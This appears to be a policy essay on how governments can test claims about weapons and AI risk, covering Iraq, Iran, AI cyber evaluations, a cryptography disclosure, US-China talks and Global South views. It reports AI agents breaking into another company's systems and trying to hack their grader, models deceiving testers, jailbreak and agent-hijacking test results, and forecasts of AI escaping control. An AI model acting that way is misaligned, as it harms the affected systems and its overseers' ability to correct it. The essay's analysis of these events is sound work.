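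Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Iran is secretly enriching its known stock to weapons grade. If inspectors who measured the stock every month would detect this 95 percent of the time, a clean report would lower the probability to 2 percent. If the ministry had only satellite images, which would reveal the work 30 percent of the time, seeing nothing would lower the probability only to 23 percent. These detection rates are invented, but inspectors' loss of access has clearly left every government outside Iran with weaker evidence, including those that ordered the strikes.

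The 2026 war also made the evidence about Iran's intentions outdated. The American judgment of March 2025 concerned a decision by Khamenei, and the attacks that began on 28 February killed him. His successors may see more reason to want a bomb than he did.

The United States discovered its mistake about Iraq's weapons by searching the country after the invasion, but it bombed Iran's nuclear sites without gaining access to them. Supporters of the strikes can credit them with prevention if Iran never builds a bomb, and can say they were right about the danger if it does. Inspectors were due at the Isfahan plant on the day the bombing began in June 2025. Before supporting such an attack, a government should ask what inspectors could still learn if the attack were delayed, and how long that would take.

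## Sorting AI risk claims by what could prove them wrong

Inspectors with enough access could have settled most of the weapons claims about Iraq, Libya and Iran. Some AI warnings are easier to check, because a tester needs only the model and a computer. Others concern events that have not happened, so access would not settle them. Before a ministry considers who is giving a warning and why, it should work out what observation would prove the warning false.

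Sorting AI risk claims by what could prove them wrong gives four kinds: claims about what an existing model can do, what a model has already done, what a rival is making or doing, and what catastrophes may happen. The table splits the last two kinds because the evidence for them varies widely.

| Claim | Who holds the evidence | What would refute it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capability: Claude Mythos Preview can break into weakly defended networks by itself | Anthropic and the testers it admits | Repeated failures in fair tests | Weeks |
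| Incident: OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems | OpenAI and the other company | The other company's records | Days or weeks |
| Rival's product: DeepSeek's models are easy to misuse | Anyone who downloads them | Different results when others repeat the tests | Weeks |
| Rival's conduct: Chinese copying of AI models' capabilities | The companies that run the models, and US agencies | Account records with an innocent explanation | Weeks if someone shares the records, otherwise perhaps never |
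| Forecast with a rough date: AI-enabled cyberattacks within months | Anyone who tracks attacks | A quiet period in which defences did not improve | Months |
| Forecast without a date: AI far more capable than humans would escape control | Nobody yet | Long, safe use of such AI | Unknown |

### What Claude Mythos Preview can do

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too powerful for general release. Such a warning is also good advertising, since it tells customers how capable the product is. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would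 get access to its strongest abilities at first. These commercial motives are a reason to want outsiders to test the companies' claims.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's government-run AI Security Institute, describes two sorts of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

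The testers had told Mythos to attack and given it access to a network that nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. They therefore concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, and a foreign minister is likely to hear only the first part of that conclusion.

A model's failure on a test can go out of date quickly. In April Mythos could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed it a month later in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also took over the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That increase could be luck, since the newer of two equally able versions would do that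 much better well over one time in ten.

The institute has also had trouble keeping its trend estimates current. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that faster rate. It is unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

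A state with no access to the model still depends on testers to whom the developer gave access. The institute is a much better source than Anthropic, because it answers to a government and published the limits of its tests. A sceptical ministry could ask it to run the model against a defended network that the ministry designed. That would test the claim most governments care about, and the institute has said it plans tests with active defences.

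### Incidents that a company reports about itself

OpenAI has published cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said in a report the following month that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

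The admission is good evidence that the breach happened, because it was embarrassing and Hugging Face could have used its own records to contradict a false account within days. It is much weaker evidence about why the breach happened. Engineers may have set up a task badly, or the models may have broken in because it helped them finish the task. The first calls for better engineering, while the second suggests that similar models could do the same elsewhere. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need the models' instructions, a full log of their actions and several repeat runs, and OpenAI holds most of that material.

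The number of published incidents is also a poor measure of danger, because it rises if agents misbehave more often, but also if more people use them or the company monitors them better. Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. A competitor that publishes no incidents may not be looking for them, and a ministry that punished OpenAI for disclosing incidents would probably discourage disclosure.

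### Accusations against Chinese models and companies

In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents using the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those using the American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their users' tasks.

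The US government had an obvious interest in this result, but it is one of the easiest AI claims to check. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a university in Nairobi or Jakarta can download them and repeat the tests. Chinese researchers could have exposed invented figures within weeks. The choice of tests is easier to dispute, because the same office selected the requests, the trick and the American models. A ministry could add other tricks and test the models in the languages its citizens speak.

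Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests showed only that certain models were easy to misuse, and American AI is also foreign to most of the world. A ministry can use the measurements without accepting Lutnick's conclusion.

Accusations about conduct are harder to check. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on the copying of AI models' capabilities, and China denied the accusation. Someone can copy a capability without stealing any files through distillation, which means sending a strong model a huge number of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. The company that runs the strong model has the best evidence, because its records show which accounts asked the questions and how often. Outsiders can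 examine the suspected copy, but a resemblance proves little because models also learn from AI-written text on the internet.

As with the disputed files on Iran, a third country has only the evidence the accuser selected and a denial the accused would have issued whether or not the claim was true. In this case, the accusers could do more to help by showing account records to a neutral examiner. That would not endanger an informant, although it might reveal how companies detect copying. Even proof of copying would show only how a Chinese company gained an ability, not that the ability is dangerous.

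### Forecasts with and without dates

In June 2026, intelligence agencies jointly warned about AI-powered attacks on advanced systems and said the timeline was "not years, it is months" (quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

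These forecasts are hard to score because "months" has no end date and a supporter could count almost any attack as confirmation. The Hugging Face breach, which came between the two warnings, was an accident. A forecast such as "by the end of June 2027, attackers using mostly autonomous AI will shut down at least three large hospitals" would be much more useful because it could be clearly proved wrong.

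As with Taiwan's abandoned bomb programme, preventing the attacks would make the warning look wrong. One partial solution is to compare those who prepared with those who did not. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on fixing computers that might mishandle the new date. Little went wrong, even in countries that had spent far less, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. A ministry could similarly compare hospitals that improved their security with those that delayed.

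Warnings that humans will lose control of AI are the hardest to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, but they do not give a date. Developers train models instead of writing their goals line by line, so a model could acquire aims that nobody chose. A capable enough model could then stop people from correcting it.

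The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and have reasons to be careful in dangerous settings. They think people can keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The British institute's shortening doubling times are evidence against slow progress in capability, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which depends more on how quickly people hand over control.

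The two sides could agree on every test result from Mythos and still disagree about the catastrophe, because they differ on whether evidence from present models applies to much stronger ones. Tests on a model too weak to escape control cannot settle that question.

Waiting would do little to show which forecast of AI risk is right. Suppose one expert gives a 50 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, another gives 1 percent, and a ministry thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is 71 percent under the first forecast and 99.5 percent under the second. After five such years, the ministry's confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50 to 42 percent. If the danger begins only when someone builds a far stronger system, years without a catastrophe before then should not change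 the ministry's confidence.

After the invasion, American teams could search Iraq and establish that the stockpiles did not exist. But the only conclusive evidence for a forecast of human extinction may be the disaster itself. This gives a ministry reason to ask for smaller predictions that can be tested sooner, though not to assume the forecast is false. Such predictions could cover whether models keep deceiving testers after developers have trained them not to, or whether agents break rules more often per task as they become more capable. People who accept the forecast and people who doubt it should both give their answers in advance, because a result that both expected would not help anyone choose between their views.

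### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

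Anthropic had been far more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, an experimental digital signature method, and on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication did little harm. HAWK then dropped out of a US standards competition, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe’s post-quantum encryption race* (2026).

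The July attacks also show how outsiders check such claims. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full break is very easy to verify, because the discoverer can share the code and anyone can test whether it recovers secret keys. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. An attack like the one on AES, which speeds up a calculation that remains impossible to carry out, needs a proof. A computer can check the proof, but experts must still confirm that the theorem describes the attack correctly.

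In December other governments had much less to work with, and the official statements were confusing. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Two days later the NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but on the same day it joined two other US bodies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

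They may be compatible. A hostile intelligence service can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a better attack. A flaw that takes ten years to exploit would therefore be serious for an embassy and almost irrelevant to someone paying a bill online. But the NSA did not give this explanation, and a ministry should not assume it is right just because it is neat.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, but he would not name them. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

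The value of Whitehouse's statement depends on what the Americans gave Britain. Suppose a ministry already thought there was a 70 percent chance that the weakness was real. If British mathematicians had the method, and would endorse a real weakness 95 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time, their endorsement would raise the probability to 98 percent. If they had only an American summary and would repeat it whether or not the weakness was real, the probability would stay at 70 percent. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that someone checked the mathematics, but he did not say who. A ministry could ask the British who checked it without asking for the method.

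A proof has an advantage over an informant's story like Curveball's because a mathematician can check the proof without trusting its author. The two companies' separate work also helps, although they did not say they had found the same weakness. If they did find the same one, it is more likely to be real, and a third laboratory is more likely to find it.

A weakness now very likely exists, but its severity is much less certain. Johnson points out that nobody has disclosed whether it merely undermines some mathematical assumptions or breaks an algorithm completely (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026). Geller reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). VandeHei reports that at least three companies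 told US officials they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026).

On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed the first real detail, from a New York Times report. The newspaper said that the weakness was in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of methods that secures web browsing, banking and cryptocurrencies, and that an attacker could exploit it without a quantum computer.

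The behaviour of informed companies had already pointed that way. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome will stop trusting certain elliptic-curve keys on 15 March 2027. Google was among the companies that had been talking to the NSA, and hurrying such changes is expensive.

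Britain's behaviour suggests that the danger is less urgent. Its cyber centre knew about the discovery but kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the most important systems. It would probably have changed that deadline if it had expected attacks within a year or two, unless it feared causing panic. Whitehouse also expected the threat to remain a matter for national security services rather than criminals.

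The companies used the announcement to argue against restrictions on their research, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration had asked them to pause work in this area and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The announcement therefore helped them in a dispute with their own government, but that does not affect whether the mathematics is correct.

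A foreign ministry has more reason to examine the NSA's motives, because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Its spying would become harder if every government upgraded its encryption, so its public advice to American organisations to upgrade is moderately good evidence that it takes the weakness seriously. But it may also know how to exploit a flaw in systems that other countries still use. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judges of their digital security.

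**Tests that would keep the method secret.** The companies could publish a cryptographic hash of their proofs, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal their contents. When they later released the proofs, anyone could confirm that the text had existed in December 2026. The hash would not show that the proofs were correct. To test that, a neutral cryptographer could create a deliberately small key and ask the companies to recover the secret, if the attack is strong enough to work at that size. This would reveal which algorithm was affected, but the newspaper report has already made that less secret. A cryptographer from a country outside the American alliances could also read the proofs in confidence.

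Publication would be the best test. The reason for delaying it should weaken as organisations replace the vulnerable systems, though some of it will remain because messages already recorded will still be exposed. If the companies still refuse to let any outsider examine the work after most systems have been replaced, a ministry should grow more doubtful that the weakness was serious.

### Checking compliance and checking the danger

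Supporters of an AI treaty often say that inspectors could verify compliance, usually by counting advanced chips, monitoring data centres or checking that nobody had trained a model above an agreed size. These checks could show whether a country had kept its promise, but they would provide almost no evidence that the forbidden model would have been dangerous.

This distinction caused less trouble with nuclear weapons, because after 1945 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, and governments argued about who was building one. With loss of control over AI, they also disagree about whether the danger exists. Someone can truthfully call a limit on AI verifiable even when nobody can verify the reason for it. Similarly, under the 2015 agreement with Iran, inspectors could measure the country's centrifuges and uranium while governments continued to disagree about what its leaders intended.

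Some treaty terms could also produce evidence about the danger. If developers had to submit their strongest models to an international testing body and share the logs of serious incidents, every member would learn something about capability and misbehaviour that they could not learn from counting chips. At present, much of the best evidence may be in Washington. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, officials have test results that bear directly on their warnings, but foreign governments cannot tell whether those results were alarming or the officials were too cautious.

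### How far the Iraq comparison goes

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has compared the politics of AI with those of the Iraq War. In his account, one of several competing factions in Washington had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made its general outlook seem right, although Iraq had not carried them out. The faction then got its war, largely through the decisions of a small elite, and handled it badly. Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster short of extinction could similarly give power to people with a prepared plan, even if the plan had little to do with the disaster. He includes people who worry mainly about an AI takeover, and says they too might choose bad policies or carry them out badly.

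That last point makes the argument more credible, since Shlegeris works on preventing such a takeover and is warning partly about his own side. The record on Iraq also supports his account of how the shock worked. American analysts already held their theory about the aluminium tubes before the attacks. The attacks changed what leaders were willing to do much more than they changed what anyone knew about Iraq's weapons.

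The comparison is weaker as a prediction of which policy would win. After an AI disaster, people who want to slow development would have a plan ready, but so would people who want the United States to build stronger AI before China does. An accident in an American laboratory might also feel more like an industrial disaster than an enemy attack, so critics would feel less pressure to unite behind the president. And September 11 is only one case, and the country targeted afterward was one that American leaders already hated.

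An AI disaster could be real evidence about whether AI is dangerous, whereas September 11 was almost no evidence about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Hugging Face breach, which led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI, was relevant evidence about the risks of autonomous agents. It was much weaker evidence that AI will one day take control from humans, and no evidence about China's intentions.

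A government facing demands for new restrictions after a disastrous accident should therefore ask how likely the accident would have seemed beforehand to people who expect an AI takeover and to people who don't. If the first group would have given it a 90 percent chance and the second 80 percent, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. The accident might justify immediate rules to prevent similar ones, but it should barely change the government's estimate of the chance of a takeover.

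## How China and the Global South hear Western AI warnings

On 12 September 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that cited the breach as a reason to slow AI development worldwide. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips away from China. Beijing responded within two days and objected mainly to the part about China.

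### A slowdown limited by the American lead

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, he did not treat the breach as one company's failure.

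Under his plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He was not asking anyone to stop training models.

In passages quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei wrote that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. To protect that lead, he proposed selling China no AI chips or chipmaking equipment and acting against companies that copy American models' abilities.

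One argument for chip controls is that holding China back gives American companies more time to be careful. If the best American models were nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, American companies could spend up to nine extra months on safety before a Chinese project overtook them. If China obtained more chips and narrowed the gap to four months, the companies would have only four.

But Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. If the American lead is shorter than that, the companies cannot get the time they need unless China slows down too, and the controls make China less willing to do so. The Associated Press noted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) that some Chinese models were already as capable as American ones by some measures. It also quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation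 on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan does not resolve the problem she raised, because Chinese officials can see that it is meant to leave China behind.

Amodei claimed both that AI could escape human control no matter who builds it and that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. He argued that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", and that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

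American critics found the second claim poorly supported. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Even with a better model, a country needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers to build and use drones. Shultz objected that Amodei had no evidence that Chinese developers cared less about losing control of AI. That objection has some merit, because the breach that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company.

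Bauschard also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. This criticism is less fair, since Amodei considered both possibilities. Amodei's worry about the United States slowing down alone is also reasonable, because outsiders cannot see inside Chinese laboratories. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

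A ministry can use the order of events to judge the second claim. In May, Anthropic argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The acceleration and the breach came later. They strengthened the case for a slowdown, but neither was evidence about China, so they left the case for chip controls roughly unchanged.

Amodei also had a commercial interest in both proposals. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company can gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. But Anthropic accepted one of the restrictions it had proposed without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. The chip controls, by contrast,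 mostly hurt Chinese developers and American chipmakers, so his support for them is weaker evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

### What Beijing objected to

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told a reporter who asked about the essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The day before, the state-run newspaper Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China.

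Neither reply gave a reason to think that AI is safe. Guo's "fearmongering" could refer to fear of AI or fear of China. The rest of his answer called for all parties to work together, which suggests that he mainly meant fear of China. A diplomat who reported only that China had dismissed the warning would have missed this distinction.

Chinese experts made the argument more carefully. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that governments should not use AI governance to lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development. He thought Washington's concern with containing China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Ma Jihua, a technology industry analyst also quoted in the article, said that individual countries should not use AI development to preserve their advantages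 and contain competitors.

Officials in Beijing would find it hard to tell whether the United States blocked a chip shipment for safety or for advantage, because export controls can serve both purposes. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage AI by managing the chips it needs. A government that fears AI would want to know where the chips are and limit how many anyone can combine, while one that fears a rival would deny chips to that rival.

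A limit meant for safety, though, would also apply to American laboratories and would loosen for a country that accepted inspectors, while one meant to preserve a lead would apply only to rivals and stay in place whatever they did. Amodei's plan mixes the two, since its pacing rules would bind American companies and its chip controls would apply to China whether or not it agreed to slow down.

Amodei's language may also have hurt his cause. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study which found that describing an adversary in hostile terms makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat. The study covered public opinion, so it is weak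 evidence of how Chinese leaders would react and more relevant to whether American voters would accept a deal.

### Washington and the companies made different claims

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who imagined things that would not happen. He favoured some guardrails, but said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause as impossible "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

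| | Amodei | Trump administration | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI itself cause a catastrophe? | Yes, perhaps within a year | Trump said the feared scenarios would not happen | Officials warn of serious risks, including loss of human control |
| Would a Chinese lead be dangerous? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should development slow down? | Yes, within the American lead | No | No |
| Should the United States keep advanced chips from China? | Yes | Yes | No |

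Trump and Amodei agreed about China but disagreed about the danger of AI, which weakens the suspicion that Washington invented the danger as an excuse for chip controls. If it had, Trump would probably have repeated the warnings instead of mocking them. The controls also predate the recent alarm. The Biden administration imposed the first broad ones in October 2022 and justified them mainly by China's military use of AI.

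A state that receives Western AI warnings should therefore not treat "the West" as a single source. When an American diplomat asks it to restrict chips, the only reason may be rivalry with China, even if the diplomat also mentions an Anthropic report about runaway AI agents. The state can ask whether the US administration accepts that report, a question the diplomat would have found awkward to answer honestly in September 2026.

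The administration's position shifted somewhat during the autumn. The White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But on 19 November Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

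### China's own warnings

On the same weekend as Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security published one of his own. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, and called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage such risks.

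Official Chinese warnings also cover loss of control, a fear that Americans often describe as a Western concern. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework is non-binding guidance. A second version followed a year later.

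Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024 several of them, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That is close to Amodei's first concern, and the scientists signed the statement two and a half years before he wrote his essay.

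These warnings are useful evidence because China, which is trying to catch up and faces chip controls, would find it convenient to call the whole threat imaginary. The scientists' statement is stronger evidence than the minister's essay. Yao had no obvious stake in America's lead, while a minister in charge of domestic security can use a threat to the regime to justify more surveillance and a larger budget.

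Even so, a ministry should not count the Chinese and Western scientists as two independent sources. They read the same papers and drafted the Beijing statement together. Their agreement shows that experts on both sides of the rivalry find the argument persuasive, but they could all be making the same mistake.

Beijing's other claims need the same scrutiny as Washington's. Its claim that Americans want to keep China behind is well supported, because Trump and Amodei have both said so, but that motive doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. China's Commerce Ministry was less convincing when it called the American accusation of copying groundless but also said that many AI companies use the technique.

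China also says that its rules keep pace with its technology. The rules are public, and some are strict. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many have had to pass a security assessment first. But much of the regulation concerns what a chatbot may say, which is little help in judging whether an agent might break into other computers. Chen's article lists incidents and dangerous capabilities disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI, but none disclosed by a Chinese company. Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents, or may not have looked for them or reported them.

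Finally, China presents itself as the country that shares AI. Jia Guide, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 that China was helping others to benefit from the technology. Sharing wins China customers and influence, so it would make this offer whether or not it believed in the dangers of AI. The offer can still benefit the countries that accept it. A university that has downloaded a Chinese model's weights can keep using them even if Beijing later stops sharing, whereas an American company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers.

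### What the talks between Washington and Beijing produced

The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and resumed talks in September 2026 during trade consultations in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), called the 2026 meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Bessent led the American side.

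Putting AI in the trade talks was practical because the channel already worked, but it makes each side's statements about safety harder to interpret. Negotiators discussing tariffs in the same week can offer cooperation on AI in return for something else, or withhold it as a bargaining tactic.

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

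Before the November meeting, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, no public statement had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found.

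Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the commitment Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The news site BigGo Finance also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and said the leaders had talked about superintelligence without defining it (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of dialogue planned for November, or whether the incident channel is working.

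Outsiders cannot check a promise about who takes part in military decisions, and "involve humans" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching a system on. The missing definition matters more for the incident channel, because unless the two sides agree on which events require an alert, each can decide that its own embarrassing accident does not.

The United States and China made no visible progress on chips. The United States tightened its limits on AI chips for China shortly before the summit, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over export controls remained unresolved. The answer to Lee's question so far is that the two countries can warn each other about accidents and discuss tests while disagreeing over chips, but they have not agreed to slow anything down.

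A working channel would give both governments better evidence than essays and press conferences do. A government gains no prestige from telling its rival that one of its own models has escaped control, so the rival has good reason to believe the message. Other countries would not receive the alert unless someone chose to pass it on.

### Three complaints from the Global South

Most governments in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, had no part in these talks and little part in earlier ones. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none.

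Officials and scholars in China and the Global South make three different complaints about Western AI warnings. A Western diplomat who mistakes all three for denial of the risk will respond to the wrong complaint.

Few governments have said that the catastrophic risk from AI is invented, though some people say so. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the United States and China in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Signing the declaration was easy, but a government that thought the danger was invented could have declined.

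The complaint comes more often from scholars. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, and three co-authors responded in 2023 to the first well-known call for an AI pause. They called the predicted apocalypse "fantasized" and wanted people to focus on harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Their argument about existing harms has held up better than their dismissal of future ones. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems without being instructed to, so loss of control is no longer wholly imaginary, though nobody has shown that it could become a catastrophe.

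Governments more often complain that the risk may be real but powerful states use it as a pretext. This suspicion is older than AI. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its 1974 nuclear test the main suppliers formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's new tests in an essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He objected to a system in which five countries kept nuclear weapons and told everyone else to go without, but he did not deny that the weapons were dangerous.

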